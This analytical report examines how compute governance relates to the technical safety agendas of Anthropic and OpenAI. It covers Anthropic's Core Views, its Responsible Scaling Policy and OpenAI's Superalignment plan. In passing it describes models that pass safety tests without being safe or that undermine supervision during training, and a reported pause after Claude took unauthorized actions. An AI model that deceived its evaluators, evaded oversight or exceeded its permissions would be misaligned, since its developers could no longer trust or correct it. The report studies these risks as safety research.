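# Compute governance and the technical AGI safety agendas of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI

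## What compute governance is, and how a safety plan can depend on it

Compute governance means using control over AI chips and data centres, or knowledge about them, to see, steer or limit who develops artificial intelligence and how fast. "Compute" is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Some compute governance already exists. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers in 2022, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of compute.

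The companies that build the most capable AI systems have published technical safety agendas, which describe the research and engineering they intend to use to make advanced AI safe. Much of that work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Such a plan may need things that no company can supply, such as time to finish the research before a competitor releases something dangerous. Compute governance is one proposed way to provide that time, so it is worth asking whether each plan depends on it and whether the company acknowledges that dependence.

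### Compute, FLOP and training runs

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, chips repeatedly pass text or other data through the model, and the training program adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. A training run is one such process from start to finish. Its size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, that it takes. This number increases with both the number of weights and the amount of data.

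AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts protein shapes, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, and OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly a hundred times as many. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than three hundred years for a training run of 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand such chips could finish it in twelve days at full speed, but in practice they take longer because they sometimes slow down or wait for one another. The biggest runs therefore happen in very big data centres.

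Running one copy of a finished model (inference) takes much less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of a few chips. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation whose researchers want governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Once a model exists, its owner can copy it or a thief can steal it, and either can run it where no inspector will find it. The natural time to intervene is therefore before the model exists, and *Beyond Training* (2026) describes current compute governance as "a governance of training".

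### What governing compute could achieve

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible uses of compute governance into three functions. Five of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI at the time but did not write on the company's behalf.

The first function, called visibility, is finding out who has compute and what they do with it. Cloud companies could identify their customers and report the largest jobs. Chip makers and resellers could record every transfer of AI chips in a shared register. An operator can often tell training from inference without reading anyone's data, because a cluster that serves customers exchanges internet traffic all day, while a training cluster mostly reads files stored on site. A US executive order from October 2023 required companies to report large clusters to the government, but President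 Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Allocation means directing compute towards some people and projects and away from others. A government might subsidise chips for universities or for defensive work such as cybersecurity. It might also use the supply of chips to change the speed of the whole field. Sastry and colleagues sketch a "compute reserve" that could do this. A public authority, or several countries together, would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price, then resell or lease them at a rate it chose. About every six months, it would review whether safety work was keeping up. If not, it might fill only half of each order and hold back the rest until the next review.

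The remaining function is enforcement. Engineers could limit how many chips can connect to one another, which would physically cap the size of a cluster. Or chips could be designed not to run a very large job until several parties had signed it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons require more than one person to authorise their use. The authors present these as possibilities, not recommendations, and disagree about which would be desirable.

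Why chips, when data, algorithms and skilled people matter as well? Sastry and colleagues point to four properties:

- **Detectable.** Large clusters need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. The data centres that train frontier models probably draw over 100 megawatts, and by one estimate only about 140 of that size existed in 2023.
- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can cut everybody else off from it, and two people cannot use the same chip's capacity at once. A published algorithm belongs to anyone who downloads it. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.
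- **Quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, and from that work out the largest training run a site could manage.
- **Made by few suppliers.** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Barnett, writing two years later, still finds the supply chain extremely concentrated.

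Algorithms do badly on the first two of these, and talent on the third, since nobody has a good way to measure it.

The same paper lists many drawbacks of compute governance. Monitoring can expose private or commercially valuable information, and an authority that decides who gets chips holds a dangerous amount of power. Some harmful models may also need little compute. A specialised biology model could fall far below any sensible compute limit, and a limit low enough to cover it would also cover many harmless projects. Sastry and colleagues therefore want controls to cover only industrial-scale AI computing, and they leave small dangerous models to other policies.

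### Better algorithms and longer reasoning

All this depends on a link between the compute a developer uses and how dangerous the resulting model is. Critics give two reasons to think this link is weakening.

First, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability. Barnett collects estimates that range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction per year. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, in two years it would take about 10²³ at the low rate. At the high rate it would take about 3 × 10²⁰, and the single chip in the earlier example could train it in three or four days.

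The other reason is the compute that models use at run time. Since late 2024 developers have offered models that work through a problem at length before they answer, and on many tasks the answers improve as the model uses more compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, describes a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that might use 10,000 times more compute at run time and perform like one trained with 10²⁷. It would fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵ and the 10²⁶ threshold in California's AI safety law. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, thinks nearly every major regulation in force or in draft has this weakness.

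Sastry and colleagues responded to the point about algorithms by arguing that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to match last year's capabilities, but don't remove the advantage of having more chips. As long as more compute still makes models more capable, the best model at any moment will come from one of the few developers with the most chips, and regulators can find those developers.

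On run-time reasoning there are now some data. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared the scores of many models on standard tests with the compute behind them. Models with more training compute scored higher at every run-time budget. On a test of hard science questions, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens (fragments of words) to match a score that the larger ones reached with about 111,000. That is some fourteen times as many. (He gives the exchange rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be twenty-five times; his own token counts come to about 1.2.)

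A fourteenfold increase in compute is not prohibitive. Three such steps would multiply compute by about 3,000, which is less than Ord allows for in his example. The thresholds still work because the gains run out. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in every period he examined, and Ord, who does not want to abandon thresholds either, agrees that present techniques reach plateaus. But on most of the tests the plateau has been moving to higher levels of compute, so this part of the reply may not remain true.

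The strength of this objection depends on what the limit is for. Training compute is still a decent way to identify and monitor the leading developers. But limiting it is a poor way to prevent everyone from acquiring a particular capability for long, unless the limit keeps falling or the research that improves algorithms also stops. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues therefore propose legal restrictions on the relevant research, along with a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

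### Four roles for compute in a safety document

People who write about AI safety mention compute for different reasons, most of which have nothing to do with governing it. Compute can play four roles, illustrated here with invented sentences.

- **Input to a forecast.** "We expect the largest training runs to grow fourfold each year, and we are preparing for the systems this would make possible."
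- **Resource for research.** "We will set aside a tenth of our chips for the safety team."
- **Trigger for safety measures.** "When a model passes 10²⁶ FLOP of training, we will test it for dangerous capabilities before anyone outside the company can use it."
- **Lever of governance.** "No company should begin a run above 10²⁶ FLOP without a licence, and chip makers should report large sales so that the licensing body can check."

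The last two are easy to run together because both contain a number. In a trigger, the number only picks out the models that deserve attention, and what follows is testing or tighter security. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend training compute in this role, as the most suitable measure currently available for picking out models that need further scrutiny. A company can set itself a trigger without anybody else's help. It binds no competitor, and it leaves the supply of chips alone. A lever works on the chips themselves, or on permission to use them, and so it needs someone with authority over more than one company. (A trigger written into law falls somewhere in between, since a regulator has to learn how much compute a developer used.)

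### Five ways a plan can relate to governance

A safety plan can also stand in different relations to the things it needs. Take a hospital that writes a plan for patients on ventilators. The ventilators need electricity, and the hospital might deal with that in any of these ways:

| Relation | Meaning | What the hospital writes about electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Part of the plan itself, with a method, someone responsible and a condition for its use | "Our engineer tests the generators every month, and they start within ten seconds of a power cut." |
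| External precondition | Something the plan needs in order to work but that other people must bring about | "Our batteries last four hours, so the grid operator must restore the supply within four hours." |
| Parallel requirement | Something the authors call necessary alongside the plan, without linking the two | "Good care also requires a reliable grid." |
| Contingency | Something to do only if the plan fails or its problem proves unsolvable | "If we cannot make the batteries last, we will ask the city for a second power line." |
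| Silence | No mention | Nothing. |

An external precondition and a parallel requirement can look alike because both concern something outside the hospital's control. But with the precondition, a reader who knows the batteries last four hours can work out which part of the plan would fail and when. A requirement for "a reliable grid" doesn't give the reader enough information to do that, however sincerely the hospital means it.

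Of the ways a safety plan can relate to compute governance, silence is the one people most often misread. A plan can depend on compute governance without mentioning it, just as a hospital that writes only about alarms and staffing still needs electricity to run its ventilators. Sometimes authors announce the omission in a scope statement, which sets out what they will and will not cover. This tells the reader that the omission is deliberate, but the plan still depends on compute governance as much as it did before.

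For an AI developer, the equivalent of electricity is often time. If a company promises six months of safety tests on every new model, but a rival can release a more capable and untested model in the third month, the tests protect only the company's own users. Governments could prevent this by limiting large training runs, which is allocation and enforcement in the terms above. Governance would be an external precondition if the company writes that its plan will fail without those limits. It would be a parallel requirement if the company writes that AI also needs sensible regulation, and a contingency if the company promises to call for a halt should the tests show that nobody can make such models safe. It would be a component only if the company itself made a definite commitment, such as capping its own training runs at a stated size and letting a named outside body inspect its chips.

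### The four documents

Four documents from three companies supply the cases:

- **8 March 2023:** Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company published it under its own name, for a general readership that was just becoming aware of AI progress, to explain its outlook and research strategy.
- **5 July 2023:** OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who were to lead the new research team that it announced, wrote it largely for machine-learning researchers and engineers whom they hoped to hire.
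- **10 January 2025:** Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*. Members of the company's Alignment Science team wrote it for AI researchers who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks and did not know what to work on.
- **April 2025:** Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Thirty authors, nearly all at Google DeepMind, set out their approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the wider field, with the hope of building agreement on standards and good practice.

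All four documents are about research, and none covers its company's whole policy. Leike and Sutskever describe their team's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing work on other risks. Anthropic counts policy among its areas of research, alongside safety and capabilities. Google DeepMind keeps its rules on dangerous capabilities in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Framework. A company may therefore hold firm views on chips and licences that its research agenda omits, so a gap in one of these texts is evidence only about that plan.

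## Anthropic's Core Views, 2023: governance as the response if safety proves unsolvable

Several of Anthropic's founders had helped develop scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves with more compute and data, and had led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Anthropic's March 2023 essay, *Core views on AI safety*, starts from that experience. More compute makes models better, and the compute used to train the largest models was growing very fast. Anthropic therefore expected AI systems to match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks, possibly within ten years.

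In 2019, Anthropic's founders thought progress might stall at problems such as logical reasoning or handling images as well as text. By 2023, models had got past both. Anthropic writes that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but that it has to prepare for what it expects rather than what it hopes for. The rest of the argument takes the speed of progress as given.

Nobody yet knew how to train a very powerful system to behave well. People supervising a system more capable than themselves would be like a chess novice who can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Anthropic also saw a danger that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or nations deploy systems they have no good reason to trust.

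Anthropic concludes from this that safety researchers must work on frontier models. Some dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also need large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers. Researchers also have to learn how well each method works as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of it. Paying to use another company's model isn't enough, because the researchers need to examine a model's inner workings and retrain it. Anthropic therefore has to build frontier models itself, even though it warns about their dangers.

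### Compute as the ground of a forecast

In the mid-2010s, some of Anthropic's future founders saw that the compute going into the largest models was growing tenfold a year. It rose about 250-fold from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-3. Anthropic guessed that it had risen another 50-fold between GPT-3 and the best models of early 2023, and expected it to grow about 1,000-fold over the next five years.

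A thousandfold increase in five years is about fourfold a year, since 4⁵ is 1,024. The older trend of tenfold a year would have given a 100,000-fold increase. But the forecast fits the pace just before the essay appeared, when growth by a factor of 50 in a little under three years was also about fourfold a year.

Anthropic thought the coming jump in capability would be much larger than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and many of its staff felt that it could bring human-level performance on most tasks. The company acknowledged that this second judgment rested on intuition. It put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%.

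The thousandfold figure leaves out better algorithms. Barnett's lowest estimate of their contribution is threefold a year, or 243-fold over five years. Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra compute, would then grow about 240,000-fold (1,000 × 243).

The essay thus treats compute as an input to a forecast and, by implication, as a resource for research, since Anthropic needs chips to train the models it wants to study. It never treats compute as a trigger for safety measures or a means of governance. Anthropic bases its figure of 1,000 on trends in the cost of compute and in spending on it, but companies choose how much to spend, and governments can restrict what they buy. The essay names compute as perhaps the most important cause of rapid progress but does not ask whether anyone should limit it.

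### Three scenarios

Anthropic does not claim to know how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. It divides the possibilities into three scenarios, plus a variant of the third, and describes a different role for itself in each.

| Scenario | How hard safety turns out to be | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are already largely sufficient | Help to bring about beneficial uses sooner, and perhaps turn to helping policymakers with wider effects, such as shifts in power between countries |
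| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, then find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them |
| Near-pessimistic | Not defined separately | Perhaps help to direct collective effort into safety research while AI progress halts |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people | Gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions can prevent dangerous AI |

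The existing techniques include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model judges and revises answers according to written principles.

Anthropic calls its research a portfolio because the same work should be useful across the range of scenarios. It expects to make the most difference in the intermediate scenario, but gives governments no role there. A race would do particular harm in that scenario, because the research could succeed if it had enough time. Anthropic describes such races earlier in the essay, but it relies on safe methods spreading among developers and does not explain what happens if a competitor ignores them or builds advanced AI first.

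### Sounding the alarm

Governance has a role in the pessimistic scenario, where Anthropic would provide evidence that safety is unsolvable and others would act to prevent the development of dangerous AI. This is a contingency in the sense introduced earlier, because it applies only if the research fails. The near-pessimistic variant goes further and includes a halt to AI progress while safety research catches up. Anthropic describes each response in about a sentence.

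Anthropic says that the failure of its safety techniques would be a key indicator that the problem is insoluble. But one would also expect several years of failed techniques in the intermediate scenario, before somebody finds one that works. A government therefore couldn't decide from failure alone whether to wait or to stop AI development.

Success would also be ambiguous. If Anthropic's training methods worked as hoped and its models passed even very hard tests of good behaviour, this might mean that safety was easy or that the models had learned to pass the tests without being safe, which would be one of the worst cases. Anthropic thinks that mechanistic interpretability, which means working out the algorithms inside a trained model, offers the best chance of telling these apart, and it calls that project a "big, risky bet". It also warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look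 optimistic until very powerful systems exist. Evidence of such a scenario may therefore come late or not at all.

The essay is equally vague about who would act. "The world's institutions" could mean the American government, an international body or an agreement among companies, and these have very different powers. The American government can restrict sales of chips, for example, but it cannot on its own inspect a data centre in China.

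Anthropic also does not name any means of preventing development. Controlling chips would be an obvious candidate, for the reasons that Sastry and colleagues give. But this would need chip registers, reporting rules and international agreements, which take time to set up. If the work began only after the alarm sounded and took two years, the compute in the largest models would grow sixteenfold in that time at Anthropic's forecast rate. Anthropic ought to find out beforehand whether such controls are feasible.

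An essay about research strategy can't be expected to include detailed governance proposals. When Anthropic posted the essay on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, a reader asked why it didn't cover the policy team's work. Jack Clark, who led that team, replied that the post was already long and that he had found no way to add policy without it seeming "inelegant / orthogonal". He wrote that his team was briefing lawmakers on how AI systems improve with scale and working with NIST, the American standards agency, on better ways to measure safety.

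The team had also spent time on the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give more American researchers access to computing power and data. Clark saw it as a way for more people to study the safety of large models. Allocating compute is a form of compute governance, so Anthropic was already taking part in compute policy in early 2023, although this plan would not help anyone halt a training run.

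Clark's answer explains why the essay doesn't discuss policy, but it doesn't give the missing details of the plan. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the essay, Matuschak finds no discussion of how the company's actions would affect other laboratories or how it would relate to governments. He also objects that the founders, funders and employees would all face strong incentives to accelerate, and that a claim to resist them needs much more justification. This objection applies directly to the pessimistic scenario, in which a company that sells advanced AI would have to announce that the technology can't be made safe.

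### Building frontier models in the meantime

Anthropic writes that signs of a pessimistic scenario may be sudden and hard to spot. It concludes that it should always act as though it may be in one "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not". Anthropic also trains frontier models, which raises the question of how it can do both.

In the LessWrong discussion, a reader asked how likely the company thought each scenario was, and an Anthropic employee answered that opinions inside the company averaged out to something like a uniform prior, with roughly equal weight on every level of difficulty. If that put the chance of the pessimistic scenario at about one in three, the employee wrote, it was "absolutely terrifying", and nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against that scenario. Even so, Anthropic then aimed much of its research at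 the easier cases, where the same effort might raise the chance of a good outcome from, say, 20% to 30%. For most of the pessimistic cases, the first goal was to recognise them.

Another commenter found this too convenient, because an even spread of probabilities lets Anthropic justify larger models whatever the facts are. The models do little harm in an optimistic world, and Anthropic needs them to sound the alarm in a pessimistic one. The commenter would have stopped scaling and worked out exactly how new abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4. They saw little reason to expect researchers to control future surprises until they could explain past ones. They added that a world in which Anthropic sounds the alarm in time is very close to one in which it is too late, and that Anthropic had made no binding commitments to ensure the better outcome.

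Anthropic's main defence is that safety research needs access to frontier models. It says that keeping safety researchers on systems far behind the frontier, out of caution, would dramatically slow vital work. Anyone raising an alarm also needs proof, and a dangerous property found in a real model would persuade more people than an argument about a hypothetical one. The company acknowledges that research done for safety could also speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and it describes its strategy as a balancing act.

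The defence is a good reason to have a capable model to study, but a weaker reason to train the next one before anyone understands the current one. How much this matters depends partly on how suddenly dangerous abilities appear. In the same discussion, Anthropic said it tended to expect "a bit of continuity", because most of the abrupt changes seen so far had unfolded over roughly tenfold increases in compute, though it would not rule out faster ones. If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about twenty months, and better algorithms would shorten that. So even on Anthropic's fairly hopeful expectation, governments might have less than two years between the first sign of a dangerous ability and its full appearance.

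The defence also uses "the frontier" to mean both a level of capability and a position relative to competitors. Anthropic's four reasons for working on large models concern what a model can do, and they would hold even if no other company existed. The pressure to keep growing comes from competitors, since a laboratory that stops scaling soon has a model far behind the best. If everyone's training runs were limited in size, researchers could still study the most capable models in existence, and Anthropic would not need to build a bigger one each year to keep up. A limit set too low would keep researchers from studying dangers that appear only near human level. Still, the dilemma that Anthropic describes for one company is partly the result of having no such limit.

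### From promised commitments to a pause rule

The critic was right that nothing in the essay was binding, but Anthropic had promised to make binding commitments that outsiders could check. Under these commitments, it would develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It also promised to let an independent organisation evaluate its models and their safety.

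Six months later Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out AI Safety Levels modelled loosely on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the protections needed for a model that had them. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to operate and copy itself without human help. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if it became able to build such a model before the protections were ready.

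Anthropic would test a model for dangerous capabilities each time its effective compute had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months to catch improvements made after training. It designed the tests with a sixfold safety margin, which has to be larger than the fourfold interval between tests for the method to work. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, for example, it should start to fail the tests at 100. A model that has just passed at 99 units must be tested again by 396, where it would fail, and training would stop well short of 600.

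Anthropic also said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee the policy. The pause was therefore a full component of Anthropic's plan, with a method, a condition and a responsible person, all of which the alarm in *Core views* lacked. But it governed only Anthropic, and it had an exception. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, the company could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions after consulting governments.

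Later versions widened that exception. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the second version allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the American government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that the whole commitment had always been conditional in principle. The summary at the front of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still made it sound unconditional, calling it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

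In February 2026 Anthropic gave up that commitment. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0, explained that it had hoped its thresholds would restrain the company and also lead other companies and governments to act, because Anthropic would show them the evidence when a model crossed one. This was a smaller version of sounding the alarm, and it mostly failed.

Biology was the clearest case. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The company applied the stricter protections as a precaution, but it admits that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by the whole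 industry. Meanwhile, governments had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.

This is the best evidence so far on the plan in *Core views*, and it counts against the plan. Anthropic gathered evidence at the frontier, as it had said it would, but the evidence was too unclear to persuade anyone. A proof that safety is impossible would presumably be harder to obtain than a measurement of what a model knows about viruses. An alarming result might be less ambiguous, but Anthropic itself expects the worst cases to be the hardest to recognise.

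### What Anthropic now says about pausing

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, dated 8 July, which Anthropic still listed as the latest at the start of December. Whether Anthropic promises to delay now depends on its competitors. Anthropic's firm promises cover "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

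| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
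| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Anything else | No promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

The last row covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic feared this situation in 2023 and now thinks it "looks likely enough" to prepare for. It reasons that a careful company that stopped alone would let the least careful ones set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. In April 2026, Anthropic added the remark about considering a pause and described that update as mostly clarification.

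Williams and Freund at first disliked the loss of the pause commitment, because a real pause would have credibly signalled danger and might have pushed governments to act. They later viewed the change more favourably, because the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, and they had doubted that the company would ever pause. The new policy also requires regular public reports on risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, respects the honesty but says that Anthropic now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. This criticism seems right for the case in the last row, where nobody outside the company can say what evidence would oblige it to stop.

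External evaluation is also only partly in place. Anthropic must have an outside reviewer examine a risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests a review. Anthropic is working towards outside review in other cases.

The role of governance has changed more than the role of compute. In *Core views*, governments were to act if safety proved impossible. Anthropic now says that keeping the risk reliably low requires measures across the whole industry, and that it can't commit to all of these alone. It thinks third parties should probably decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case is good enough. This is an external precondition, because Anthropic identifies which protections it can't promise and who else would have to act to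 provide them. Williams and Freund draw the natural conclusion that a company which believes this should push much harder for regulation.

Anthropic does not recommend limits on compute in the policy, which uses compute mainly to measure progress. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold, and at double the pace it would grow 81-fold. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead lasts only as long as the lead does, so how long it can pause depends on how quickly competitors catch up. Restricting their training runs would lengthen that time, as would any other rule that slowed them.

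Anthropic has paused some training anyway at least once. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reported the pause at the start of September, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for the whole field to pace itself.

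## OpenAI's Superalignment plan, 2023: governance and alignment in separate documents

Four months after Anthropic published *Core views*, OpenAI announced a much more definite plan. Anthropic had spread its research over several scenarios because it didn't know how hard safety would be. OpenAI chose one main method, set a four-year deadline, and promised a fifth of its computing power. The plan addressed superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever thought such systems could arrive within the decade and could even cause human extinction. They focused on superintelligence rather than AGI because they were unsure how fast the technology would develop and preferred to prepare for the harder case.

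### The automated alignment researcher

The plan starts from the problem that people can't reliably supervise a system much smarter than themselves, a problem Anthropic also saw. With such a system, reinforcement learning from human feedback would reward whatever looked right to the raters, and OpenAI said it had no replacement for this method.

Leike and Sutskever did not propose to find the whole replacement themselves. Their team would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, an AI system able to do the work of a person in the field. People have some hope of checking a colleague at their own level. OpenAI would then run this system on vast amounts of compute and use its discoveries to align a stronger system, which could help with a stronger one still, and so on up to superintelligence. (Google DeepMind's 2025 approach also gives AI systems a part in safety research.)

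Everything depends on the first automated researcher, because one with hidden aims could corrupt all the work that follows. OpenAI set out three tasks for making sure of it:

1. **Find a training signal that scales.** Other AI systems would help people to judge difficult work. A reviewer who can't find the error in ten thousand lines of code may still be able to confirm it once an assistant points to the line. The team also wanted to learn how models generalise from tasks that people can supervise to tasks that they can't.
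2. **Validate the result.** Automated searches would look for situations in which the model misbehaves, and automated interpretability tools would look for problems in its inner workings.
3. **Stress-test the whole process.** The team would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its techniques detected the worst kinds.

The stress test is the most persuasive of these, because the researchers know the right answer in advance. If they hide a hundred misaligned models among sound ones and their tools find sixty, they know roughly how far to trust the tools when they find nothing. But they can only plant kinds of misalignment they know how to produce. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that future models might detect and undermine supervision during training, and a model that could do this might not resemble any the team had planted.

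Mistakes can also accumulate from one system to the next. If each system had a 95% chance of aligning its successor, all ten steps in a ten-step chain would succeed only about 60% of the time. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many steps it would need, or how sure it would have to be before taking each one.

The plan also has a timing problem. A system that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research too, since both consist largely of designing experiments, writing training code and interpreting results. OpenAI called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem", which makes a system that is good at alignment alone implausible. So as soon as the plan's main tool exists, its owner could also use it to make models more capable, and any competitor with a similar system could do the same.

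OpenAI can choose how to use its own automated researchers, but a rival could use similar systems solely to improve capability and finish first. In the same way, a rival can get ahead with an untested model while a company is still running safety tests. The plan therefore very nearly requires a limit on everyone's training runs, although OpenAI never states this.

### One sentence on governance

OpenAI mentions governance once, when it writes that managing the risks of superintelligence will require, among other things, "new institutions for governance" and a solution to the alignment problem. It follows this with a question about alignment and says nothing more about the institutions.

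Leike and Sutskever evidently believed that alignment research alone would not be enough, since they listed governance institutions as necessary too. But they didn't describe what the institutions would do or when the world would need them. Their deadline of July 2027 applied only to the research, and four years is a short time to set up an international body.

OpenAI also planned to share its results widely and regarded the safety of other developers' models as an important part of its work. It was consulting experts from other disciplines on related social problems. Sharing a method helps competitors who want to build safely and don't know how, but it does much less to influence those who know the method and skip it to save time.

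### A fifth of the compute

In the plan, compute is a resource for research. OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" on superintelligence alignment over four years. This was a large commitment for safety research, but the amount was fixed in July 2023 while the company kept buying chips. If OpenAI's total compute had grown fourfold a year, the rate Anthropic forecast for the largest models, the promised compute would have been about 0.3% of the total after three years and less than 0.1% after four.

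That matters because the plan needs the most compute at the end. The early work consists of experiments on existing models. OpenAI would need the "vast amounts" only once it had an automated researcher and wanted to run it at scale, and by then the pledge would cover a tiny part of the compute the company owned. OpenAI could have added more, and it expected many other teams to contribute, but it promised no further compute.

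OpenAI's pledge to give a fifth of its chips to safety also did not limit how fast it could train larger models with the rest.

### The fallback in a footnote

OpenAI admitted that success was not guaranteed, but its only provision for failure is in a footnote. The footnote first defines success as producing evidence and arguments that convince other machine learning and safety researchers. This is a demanding standard, and a good one, because OpenAI would not be the judge of its own work. The footnote adds that if OpenAI lacked a very high level of confidence in its solutions, it hoped its findings would let it and the community "plan appropriately".

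The footnote is a contingency in this report's terms, but it is even less specific than Anthropic's plan to sound the alarm, which at least had the purpose of preventing dangerous development. In July 2027, for example, the team's tools might detect 90% of the misaligned models it plants, while OpenAI has enough chips to train a system far more capable than any person. Planning appropriately might then mean waiting five years, training the system but keeping it inside the company, or going ahead while the research continues. The footnote is compatible with all three. It doesn't specify how much confidence is enough, and it gives nobody the authority to hold back the next training run.

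### The governance proposal of May 2023

OpenAI had published its ideas about what the new institutions should do 44 days earlier, on 22 May, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Sutskever, one of the leaders of the Superalignment team, wrote that post with Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president.

The post begins with coordination among the leading developers. Governments might set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or developers might agree to limit how much frontier AI capability grows each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement.

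That organisation would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It would have authority over any effort above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Companies could start by adopting some of these rules voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would need no licences or audits.

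OpenAI wrote that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" towards making such an agency workable. This is a form of compute governance, mostly what Sastry and colleagues later called visibility. The agency would supervise anyone above the compute threshold, and tracking would help it find them. OpenAI did not propose a cap on the size of training runs.

It also left open how to measure a yearly limit on capability. One way would be to limit the growth of effective compute. If the agreement allowed a fourfold increase each year and better algorithms supplied a threefold increase, developers could add only a third more hardware. If algorithms improved sixtyfold, the high end of the estimates Barnett collects, developers would have to cut their hardware to a fifteenth. An agency that watched only chips and power stations would miss much of the growth it was supposed to control.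 It would also need to look inside the companies, which may be why OpenAI included audits and inspections.

The third item in the post, technical safety, is two sentences long. They say that the world needs to be able to make a superintelligence safe, and that this is an open research question on which OpenAI and others are working hard.

### Two tracks without a connection

Together, the two documents cover most of what a full plan would need. The May post proposes a way to slow development, and the July announcement describes research that would use the time. OpenAI wrote no rule linking the two, though a natural one would be "Frontier capability may double each year while the stress tests catch 99% of planted models, and may not grow at all if they catch fewer."

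As a result, neither document explains what should happen to one effort if the other fails. If the alignment research fell behind, the yearly limit might become stricter, but the May post doesn't tie the limit to research results. If governments had created no agency by 2027, OpenAI might slow down alone or require stronger evidence of safety before each step, but the July announcement doesn't address that case.

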